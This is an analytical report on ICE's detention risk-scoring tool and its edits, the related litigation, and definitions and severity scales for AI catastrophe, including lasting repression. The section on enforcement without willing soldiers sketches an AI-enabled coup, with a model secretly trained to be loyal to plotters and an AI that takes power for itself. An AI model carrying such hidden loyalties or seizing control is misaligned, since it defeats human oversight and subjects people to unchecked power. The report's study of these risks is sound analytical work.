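After ICE arrests an immigrant, it must decide whether to hold that person until the immigration courts rule on deportation. Since 2013, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has made a recommendation in most cases. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to publish the program's method, and they estimate that it guides decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

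Obtaining the scoring method took years of records requests and a lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, first said it had no records describing the scoring, but later released more than 1,700 pages. Evans and Koulish also asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors, but received nothing that explained the choice.

Congress requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE can decide whether to release them, hold them, or set a bond, a deposit of at least $1,500 that they must pay to leave custody. The tool matters most for this second group, because risk is the legal justification for holding them.

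### How the tool scores people

An officer first asks about "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. The program then checks immigration records to see whether detention is mandatory. Next it calculates a score for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and a score for the risk that the person will flee, mostly from an interview.

In the original version, a low-severity offence such as a traffic violation added 2 points to the danger score, and a robbery added 6. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence added 7, even without a conviction. A total of 5 made someone a medium risk and 12 a high one. Community ties reduced the flight-risk score, by 1 point for living with close family and 2 for having an American spouse or child. Having no stable address added 2. Only people who scored −5 or lower counted as a low flight risk.

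The program then used the two risk levels to choose one of four recommendations. It recommended release only if both risks were low. If either was high, it recommended detention with a bond, and it referred most other combinations to a supervisor. The fourth recommendation, detention without bond, was mainly for people whose detention was mandatory.

The officer records whether they agree with the tool's recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Supervisors must explain why if they reject the recommendation, but they can accept it without looking at the factors behind it. The detained person can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but may wait weeks for a hearing, and many have no lawyer to request one. Neither the detainee nor the judge sees the recommendation. Evans and Koulish conclude that the recommendation often becomes the final decision.

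### The edits from 2014 to 2017

ICE changed the algorithm's points, cut-offs and recommendations. The table applies successive versions of the algorithm to three hypothetical men, each of whom has lived with his American wife at the same address for over six months. None has valid identification, a previous deportation or a vulnerability. The first entered the country illegally in 2005, and the other two did so in June 2014.

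| Rules from | Possible recommendations | Came in 2005, no criminal record | Came in 2014, no criminal record | Came in 2014, drink-driving charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Release; supervisor decides; detain with bond; detain without bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| January 2014 | The same four | Release | Release | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | Release; supervisor decides; detain without bond | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
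| June 2017 | Supervisor decides; detain without bond | One of those two | One of those two | One of those two |

Under the first version, the men without a criminal record score −4 for flight risk, one point short of release. A valid identity document would have given them that point.

The 2014 edit gave family ties more weight, which helped people with no record. It also lowered the cut-offs for danger and removed the bond recommendation for many people in the high-danger group. An internal email that Evans and Koulish obtained shows that one aim was to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. ICE had introduced the tool partly to make staff decisions more consistent, but was now adjusting it to match how staff already made them.

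The 2015 edit followed President Obama's decision to concentrate on deporting certain groups, including recent arrivals. Entering illegally after 1 January 2014 now added 14 flight points, enough by itself to make someone a high risk. ICE dropped most of the evidence about flight that the tool had previously used, including whether a person had absconded before, and the tool stopped recommending bond for anyone. Evans and Koulish argue that priority for deportation differs from the likelihood of fleeing, so the tool no longer measured what its labels described. The entry date may have some value as evidence, since recent arrivals may have weaker ties than long-term residents, but 14 points far outweighed a family, a home and all the other ties the tool still counted.

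On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations.

### Hausman's study of the June 2017 edit

Because this edit took effect on a single day, it is an unusually good test of how much the recommendation influenced officers. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses ICE's records to compare decisions shortly before and after that date. The people ICE arrested in early June should have resembled those it arrested in late May, so a sudden change in outcomes probably came from the edit. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity in time.

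The chance of release, with or without a bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. ICE had also changed how the tool scored flight risk and cut the number of cases it referred to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

After the tool began to recommend detention for people it would previously have released, officers rejected only slightly more of its recommendations. The increase should have been far larger if officers had been judging each case for themselves. Supervisors then cancelled out part of the increase by overruling officers who wanted to release someone.

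Before the edit, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials follow detention recommendations so closely. In one study of criminal courts that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Much of the difference may be because judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to the managers who edited the tool.

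The study can't separate the effect of the new flight scores from the effect of removing "release". A comparison over time would also include the effect of any other instruction officers received on the same day. Hausman's earlier analysis of ICE data was evidence for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the tool, according to Midpage's case summary, *Velesaca v. Wolf*. The later study, however, appeared in an academic journal, and its estimate is more conservative than a simple before-and-after count. One such count, a Reuters finding cited by Evans and Koulish, is that detention of people without criminal records tripled after the edit. ICE was also arresting more such people by then, so the edit can't account for the whole increase.

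A fall of five percentage points, applied to 350,000 decisions, would mean about 17,500 more people in detention a year if the effect lasted and was the same everywhere. If each of them waited just two weeks to see a judge, together they would lose about 670 years of liberty. Surveys that ask people to compare time in jail with other harms can be used to weigh that loss. Death counts give a very different impression of the system's scale. According to an NBC count cited by Evans and Koulish, 24 people died in ICE custody between Trump's inauguration and June 2019, while ICE booked more than 373,000 people into detention in the 2019 fiscal year alone.

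### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence group, sued ICE's New York office, alleging that since 2017 it had had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. Their case, *Velesaca v. Decker*, relied on ICE's own data. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, ICE released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only 3% from then to September 2019. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) gives the second figure as 4%.

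Newsday reports figures from a later court order that cover everyone in the case, not only people rated low-risk.

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The first row averages over a period in which practice changed a great deal. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, broke down the New York data by year, leaving out people whose detention was mandatory. The office held 60% of the rest without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015 and 94% in 2016. Much of the decline therefore came after the edit under Obama that removed bond, but before ICE removed "release".

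New York supervisors set a bond for 1,111 people in 2013 and for one person in 2016. They still had the legal power to set bond, but the tool no longer recommended it. The effect of the 2017 edit is clearer among people the tool rated low-risk for both danger and flight. ICE released 30% to 40% of them after the 2015 edit, but fewer than 5% after June 2017.

On 31 March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction ordering the office to end the practice and assess each person individually within 48 hours of arrest, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs soon returned to court. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, they alleged that an ICE official had revealed that the agency refused to stop using the altered tool.

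The parties settled in March 2022. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), ICE agreed to consider each person's circumstances, complete a worksheet for each decision and send the plaintiffs' lawyers regular data from the tool for three years. ICE did not admit that it had ever had a no-release policy, and the agreement did not guarantee anyone's release.

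It also did not require ICE to repair the tool. Instead, ICE had to tell its New York officers that the program could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, that release and bond were always available to people in discretionary detention, and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker". This was a reasonable attempt to weaken the default without rewriting the software, but the last row of the table suggests that it failed. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), the plaintiffs returned to court in March 2025, alleging that the office had released one person and offered no bonds since January 2024.

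Later that year, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and had made "no meaningful changes". The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the judge ordered a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply. Biden was president for most of the period the ruling covered, so the low release rate was not unique to Trump's administrations.

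### Mandatory detention in 2025 and 2026

By then ICE had a more direct way to keep people in custody. According to a practice guide from the ACLU (2026), the government had for decades generally treated people who entered illegally and were later arrested inside the country as eligible for release on bond. An ICE memo of 8 July 2025 reclassified them as "applicants for admission", a legal category traditionally read as covering only people at or near the border. The National Immigration Forum's *Reclassifying Applicants for Admission* explains that their detention is mandatory under the new reading.

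One of the people affected is Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha, who had lived in Massachusetts for two decades, had a wife and two children, and ran a small construction business. The tool's original flight score would have counted such ties in his favor, but under the 2025 policy they do not affect whether ICE may hold him.

Hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the mandatory detention policy (Villagran, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026). Nine of the 11 federal appeals courts to consider the government's interpretation have rejected it, according to *The Supreme Court Will Hear the Case* (The BL:UF, 2026). The same article estimates that the outcome could affect up to 6 million people. On 1 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Barbosa da Cunha's case (CBS News, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*, 2026).

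Little is publicly known about what the tool does now. The settlement's description of its two remaining recommendations dates from March 2022. In a January 2026 agreement over where to hold one detainee, in *Hernandez v. McElroy* (Southern District of New York, 2026), the government mentioned "detainee risk classification" as a factor in choosing a detention site. That may refer to this tool, which also recommends how securely to hold people, but the passage does not name it.

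If ICE still uses the tool as Evans and Koulish describe, the memo has removed much of the tool's influence over who is released. The program automatically recommends detention without bond for people whose detention is mandatory and uses their danger score only to assign a security level. The New York settlement would give these people little protection, since it covers only discretionary detention. If the Supreme Court rejects the policy, ICE will again have to decide whether to detain each of them, possibly with a tool that cannot recommend release.

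### Whether this was automation or policy

Arguably, none of this was the work of an autonomous system. Officials decided to detain more people and edited the tool to match, and a human supervisor signed every decision. Hausman also describes the 2017 edit as a policy decision that ICE carried out through software.

The New York data strongly support this objection. In February 2017 the homeland security secretary told officers to stop treating some immigrants as lower priorities for enforcement. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors then overrode the tool much more often for people it rated a low danger to the public. The override rate rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May, before ICE had removed the "release" recommendation. It fell quickly in June, when the tool's recommendations came to match the supervisors' decisions more closely. *The Human Factor*, a study of the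 tool's earlier years, also finds that ICE agents' political preferences mattered. The 2025 memo later showed that ICE could detain even more people without a risk score.

The tool was not the main cause of mass detention, and better software would not have prevented it. But this report counts a system as autonomous if no one actually decides each case, even when people wrote the rule it follows, as they do for a landmine.

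Formally, the tool falls just short of the definition, because its recommendations take effect only after a supervisor approves them. In practice, whether it fits depends on the recommendation. When the tool refers a case to a supervisor, a person makes the decision. Officers rejected most of its release recommendations, so those were not automatic either. Its detention recommendations do fit the definition, because officers almost never rejected them and hardly changed their behaviour when ICE greatly widened the group that received them. That change gave officers no new information about the people affected, but about half of those who would otherwise have been released stayed in custody.

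Officers may have followed the tool because they took each recommendation as an order from their managers. If so, the tool conveyed management policy, and the signature on each file was not an independent judgement. European rules don't bind ICE, but the tool's detention recommendations resemble the SCHUFA credit scores that the EU's highest court treated as automated decisions. ICE supervisors had the authority to disagree, but a supervisor who could approve a detention without looking at the reasons for it would have trouble meeting Britain's test of meaningful human involvement.

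Some of the harm came from error rather than policy. Evans and Koulish found that the tool wrongly classified people facing deportation over domestic violence or protection orders as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed those charges as grounds for it. ICE then told these people in its paperwork that they could not ask a judge to review their detention. The program could repeat this error in every such case without any official having chosen it.

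The policy was also harder to notice because ICE made it through software. An open rule that low-risk immigrants must stay in jail would have invited an immediate challenge. ICE changed the tool in June 2017, but the New York plaintiffs, who first had to sue for the data, did not file their case against the policy until 2020.

Yet without the rating the tool recorded for each detainee, the plaintiffs could not have shown that ICE was jailing people it considered low-risk. Chugh (2022) argues that risk tools can improve due process for detained immigrants, and the lawsuit suggests how. If detainees and judges could see the score and a public record of every edit, detainees would have something specific to contest. This would help less if officers could still ignore every recommendation to release.

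A law limited to frontier models would not address these harms, because the detention tool only adds up points from fixed tables. In 2011, ICE even wrote instructions for doing the same assessment on paper. California's law has this limit, and it also excludes lawful federal activity.

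## Lasting repression in models of AI catastrophe

California's law limits "catastrophic risk" to casualties and property damage. For more than twenty years, philosophers have used a wider idea of catastrophe that includes futures in which few people die but a repressive government subjects all of humanity and never loses power. Some of them put such futures in the same category as human extinction.

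### Bostrom and Ord on existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the best-known definition of existential risk. It describes a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. A harm's intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their chance to live the sort of life they want. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person include a life sentence in prison as well as death.

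Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers outcomes that need not kill anyone. In one of Bostrom's examples, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and imposes its own values on everyone.

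*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a 2012 version with three grades of severity. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin someone's quality of life, while a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life.

Both versions can put lifetime imprisonment in the same grade as death, which no casualty threshold does. But they make few distinctions among less severe harms. Bostrom's example of an endurable personal harm is a stolen car, and four years in prison would usually be endurable too, because the prisoner gets out. Even a worldwide Nazi-style regime would count as endurable for humanity if it lasted only a decade, although Bostrom calls that prospect extremely horrible and says it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

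The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks by the loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, Ord further divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The entry suggests North Korea as a stable example within one country. A dystopia can also persist when nobody wants it but people can't coordinate a way out, or when most people like it even though it lacks most of what makes life valuable.

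These definitions are hard to use in a law or a survey, because how much potential humanity has lost depends on what one values. According to the same entry, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call a permanently comfortable world a dystopia if a far happier one had been attainable. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, raises a second difficulty, which is whether to define a catastrophe by the prospects at the time or by how things turn out. Suppose a world dictatorship looks permanent when it takes power but collapses after 80 years. It would be an existential catastrophe on the first approach but perhaps not on the second, although the people who lived and died under it were harmed just as much either way.

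### Caplan on why totalitarian states ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines whether such a regime could last. Caplan writes that brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

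If that is right, a government that wanted only obedience could rule with far fewer deaths. Soviet history supports this. In chapter extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that internal killing fell greatly after Stalin's death in 1953, yet the Communist Party kept power until 1991. Anyone who judged the regime by its death toll would have thought the problem mostly solved almost four decades before the party lost power.

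Caplan mainly asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks their weak point is succession, because a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. A state that competes with freer countries has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas, which may destroy their commitment, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any move towards world government, which would remove that competition.

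In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 0.5% per century. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are guesses, and Caplan's predates today's AI. His also covers only a world government that lasts at least a millennium, so it excludes a national dictatorship that rules a billion people for a century.

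### Four premises about AI

According to 80,000 Hours, war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought totalitarian states down. AI could make repression permanent if it removed all of these causes, which requires four premises:

- The government can watch people cheaply enough to stop a revolt before it starts.
- It can enforce its orders without willing soldiers or police.
- It survives the death of its leader with its aims intact.
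- No rival state can defeat it or undermine it by example.

The first three would also make a national dictatorship harder to remove, so the argument matters even if a world government is unlikely.

### Cheap surveillance

Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when people who hold a large enough share of local military power coordinate a rebellion. A government can prevent this by controlling schools and news media and hiding spies among the population, and then doing the same to its own officials. But human spies are expensive, and people have to read their reports. In Xinjiang, the police platform produced more alerts than officials could properly check. An AI system that could follow up every alert would remove that limit, and it could also watch the officials.

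The main objection is that plotters are rare, so even an accurate system could flag far more innocent people than plotters, as face recognition can in a crowd. A government willing to lock up everyone it flagged could still break up the plot, but the false arrests would weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to obey if the police may arrest them anyway. People under surveillance also learn to hide what they think, which can leave a ruler with a great deal of data and little idea of who is loyal. Cheap surveillance is therefore a less complete defence against revolt, though it would still make organising one much more dangerous than it was in 1989.

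### Enforcement without willing soldiers

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes ignore orders. A ruler who could replace them with machines would need the consent of far fewer people. In 2025, researchers developed the scenario of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI systems to do work that earlier plotters needed an army and a civil service to do. A head of state might order the armed forces to adopt systems that obey one person. Someone at an AI company might instead secretly train a model to be loyal to the plotters before the government buys it. Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration* that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could then let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule.

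Software cannot yet do most of the physical work of repression. Soldiers choose the targets for the Israeli army's turrets in the West Bank, and the campaign in Xinjiang needed large numbers of police and officials to visit homes and run camps. Even a robot police force would depend on people for power, parts and repairs until machines could provide them too, and those people could go on strike. This objection is strong today, but it depends on robots remaining unable to do this work, which is not guaranteed.

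The plotters would also have to trust their AI. An AI with its own goals might help them take power and then keep it for itself. That risk gives careful plotters a reason to hesitate, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

Ordinary people's consent may also restrain dictators less now than the argument assumes. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that dictators have to follow public opinion or face overthrow. Caplan (2008), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replies that this seriously overestimates the power of revolution. If Caplan is right, AI would take away a weaker protection. But soldiers and officials matter more to a ruler than the general public does, and they are the people an AI-enabled coup would replace.

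### Succession and rivals

Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he did, and after Mao Zedong's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives. An AI that kept enforcing a founder's wishes might prevent that kind of change. Its goals would not change and it would not retire, so nobody would need to train a new generation of believers to run the police.

However, someone would still need the authority to change the system's instructions, and a succession crisis would become a struggle for that authority. The founder could avoid this by making the instructions impossible to change, but then the regime could not correct its mistakes. AI might therefore postpone the succession problem for a long time, but it is less clear that it would solve it.

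AI gives the least support to the remaining premise, that the regime would survive its foreign rivals. Hitler's government fell because other countries defeated it in a war, and AI would give a regime's rivals better weapons too. To be safe from them, a regime would need a large and lasting lead over every rival, or a world government. AI could still help a closed country avoid Caplan's dilemma, since a country that used AI to do its research might keep up with its rivals without sending its brightest students abroad. Repression that outlasts its founder in one country is therefore considerably more plausible than permanent repression everywhere.

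### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control without a coup or a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people to function. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gave even autocratic governments a reason to educate their people, which the paper says helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

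In Kulveit and colleagues' account, disempowerment begins when AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't, so wages stop being people's main source of income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment relative if people might still live comfortably, and absolute if people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems have outbid them.

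Gradual disempowerment would count as lasting subjection if people could no longer contest or escape the system that ruled them, even if no one had planned it. It might involve little violence at first, but a state that no longer needed its people would have less to lose by repressing them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war or a chip shortage could interrupt it, and so could voters who saw their jobs disappearing while they still had the power to object. Kulveit and colleagues expect business pressure to weaken the voters' opposition, but that is a prediction about politics and does not follow from the technology.

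Existing states also provide evidence for and against the argument. Governments that live on oil revenue often give their citizens little say, as the argument predicts, yet Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners no longer work, yet in many democracies they are among the voters politicians least want to upset. These comparisons are limited because no country has yet done without human workers. Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among people whose labour the state depends on.

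### Why forecasters count deaths

In everyday use, people tend to narrow the wider definitions to deaths. The description of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book defines its subject as risks that could cause "death and destruction on a global scale", then lists totalitarianism among them. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the technology ethics institute IEET, observes that writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction more often than they use it in Bostrom's sense.

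The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which asked experts and skilled forecasters about threats to humanity, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Grey and Segerie also set the threshold for catastrophe at roughly 10% of humanity, but they count people affected rather than deaths. One of their examples is authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people.

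The table compares these definitions using invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Bostrom's 2002 grading | 10% of humanity affected | 10% killed in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency wrongly detains 10,000 people for a month | Local, endurable | No | No |
| A government keeps a billion people under total surveillance for 50 years, then falls | Local, terminal for many | Yes | No |
| A pandemic kills a billion people in two years, and civilisation recovers | Global, endurable | Yes | Yes |
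| A world government rules everyone and nobody can ever remove it | Global, terminal | Yes | No |

Tournament organisers have good reasons to count deaths. Forecasters can compare estimates only if they have the same event in mind, and they are much more likely to agree on whether 800 million people have died than on whether a government is totalitarian. Permanence is even harder to establish, since nobody could settle Caplan's 5% estimate for at least a thousand years, and it might take two thousand.

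The advantage of using a death count is smaller than it looks for the most extreme questions. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction after the event, and many of the people who make forecasts about the year 2100 won't live to see the results. In these cases, a death count mostly gives the question a shared meaning, and other definitions could do that too if written carefully enough.

Counting only deaths can make some policies look better than they are. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system would cut the chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2% to 1%, but add a 2% chance of a tyranny that nobody could remove. A forecaster who counted only deaths would record an improvement. Caplan's chapter similarly warns that countries uniting against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat. He may be too suspicious of international cooperation, but we can't tell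 from a forecast that counts only deaths.

Counting deaths may also reveal gradual disempowerment too late. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in extinction, but in their account people would lose the power to prevent those deaths long before they happened.

80,000 Hours knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on stable totalitarianism. Death-based definitions may not be the cause of this neglect, since the charity also considers the problem hard to make progress on.

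Forecasters could ask about repression directly, but the question would need a high threshold. Hadshar reports that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so a threshold based on elections alone would already count most of humanity as repressed. A better question might be whether, by 2050, one government will rule more than 10% of the world's people while holding at least 1% of them in custody without trial. Researchers could check that with detention records and satellite images of camps, though less reliably than a death toll. To measure persistence, forecasters could also ask whether the same ruling group will still be in power 20 years later. That is much shorter than permanent rule, but forecasters might learn the answer in their lifetimes.

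## Severity scales that rank different kinds of AI harm

A government choosing which AI risks to work on first has to decide whether a tyranny is worse than a pandemic, a question that a forecaster who counts only deaths can avoid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons explicit by putting deaths, lost money, lost rights and lost privacy on one five-level scale, which 272 experts used to rate 24 AI risks.

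### How the experts rated the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

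Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed expertise in, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. An expert might give 10 points to level 1, 20 to level 2, 30 to level 3, 25 to level 4 and 15 to level 5, for an average severity of 3.15. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

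### The five levels

Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from earlier work by the research centre CSET and by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the study. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table summarises five.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most, limited restrictions | At most, slight irregularities | At most, a contained leak of basic data |
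| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
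| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or millions | Authoritarian takeover | Data on over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Abolition of rights, or a global human rights catastrophe | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

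Unlike California's law, this scale covers the hypothetical case of 10,000 people wrongly detained for a month. That harm would probably rate as "substantial", the same level as a few dozen deaths. The scale also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, because experts estimate harm over five years. One expert treated AI-assisted fraud costing $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which makes sense if the losses are added up over the five years, to $100 billion.

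The scale handles some real cases less well. In Chile, 182 people came to one hospital with eye injuries probably caused by police projectiles. If "casualties" means only deaths, those injuries are "minor", no matter how many people lost an eye. If the word includes the wounded, as it often does, 182 casualties are too many for level 3 and the injuries become "severe". In Xinjiang, the detentions fit "severe" in the rights column, while the surveillance might count as "catastrophic" in the privacy column. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and given less attention to others.

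Even the two columns with clear numbers match poorly. The top of level 3 equates 99 deaths with $100 million, or about $1 million per death, while the top of level 4 equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. California's threshold equates 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per casualty.

The catastrophic level originally began at a loss of $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after an advance test of the survey with six experts showed that some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. This left a loss of $50 billion without a level, and one participant asked which box to use.

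### How close power centralisation came to weapons

The table gives the results for the four risks with the highest average severity. The ranges are 95% intervals, which indicate how much the averages might vary with a different sample of experts.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
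| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |

Power centralisation came within 0.02 of weapons and cyberattacks on average severity, and within three percentage points on the chance of catastrophe. The intervals overlap too much to tell from this study which risk is worse. The ratings also came from partly different groups, since 84 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 80 in power centralisation.

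When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralisation. This result is useful because everyone saw the same list and nobody had to use the severity scale.

These results are good evidence that specialists take a mainly non-lethal risk about as seriously as weapons, but weaker evidence about repression. The definition of power centralisation that the experts saw described power and resources collecting in a few hands and the resulting inequality. It did not mention detention or surveillance. One expert gave points to "severe" because dominant companies could wipe out promising start-ups, costing between $100 million and $10 billion. Another pointed to the growing share of the American stock market held by ten large companies. Some of the 18% may therefore have little to do with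 subjection to unchecked power.

The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. This matters less for comparing two risks if both panels overestimate to a similar extent.

### Moving one anchor

Each entry in the scale is an anchor, an example that experts use to judge how bad a level is. Saeri and colleagues admit that the anchors at one level may not be equally severe. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. That would be reasonable if, as some philosophers argue, such repression could become permanent.

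A small change of this kind could alter the ranking. If the scale had a sixth level for harms as bad as 100 million deaths, and half of the 18 points for catastrophic power centralisation were about lock-in, moving those nine points up one level would add 0.09 to the average and put power centralisation first. This split of the points is invented, because the survey did not ask experts which kind of catastrophe they had in mind. The table also shows two other changes.

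| Change to the scale | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 3.47 | Weapons |
| Nine points for lock-in move up to level 6 | 3.49 | 3.56 | Power |
| The same, and 12 points for attacks killing over 100 million people also move up | 3.61 | 3.56 | Weapons |
| Only five points for cyberattack losses move down to level 4 | 3.44 | 3.47 | Power |

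The third row matters because an engineered pandemic might kill 100 million people too, so a sixth level could not fairly be reserved for tyranny. The last row reflects a doubt about whether losing $100 billion, spread across the world economy over five years, is as bad as a million deaths. Someone could reasonably think it is much less bad.

The averages also treat every step on the scale as the same size, so moving from negligible to minor harm counts as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. For example, competitive dynamics and weapons have the same average, even though the experts thought weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophic probabilities are more useful than the averages for readers who care mostly about the worst outcomes.

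Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on better anchors. The study could remove obvious mismatches such as the gap in the money column. But whether lock-in is worse than a million deaths is largely a question of values, and AI specialists have no special authority on that. Health researchers and survey designers have other methods for measuring what the public thinks.

Another remedy would be to ask experts to estimate each kind of harm separately, so that readers could apply their own weights. With 24 risks, ten kinds of harm and two scenarios, each expert would have to make as many as 480 estimates instead of 48. A shorter survey could cover only the five or six highest-ranked risks.

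The scale is still better than an unstated comparison. A legislature that lets developers ignore detention has also decided how much detention matters, without writing down its reasoning. Because the study's scale and data are published, critics can identify the anchor they dispute.

### Describing harms without a common scale

Under the United Nations test of severity, companies judge a harm's scale (its gravity), scope and irremediability separately and without anchors, so they don't have to decide how many detentions equal a death.

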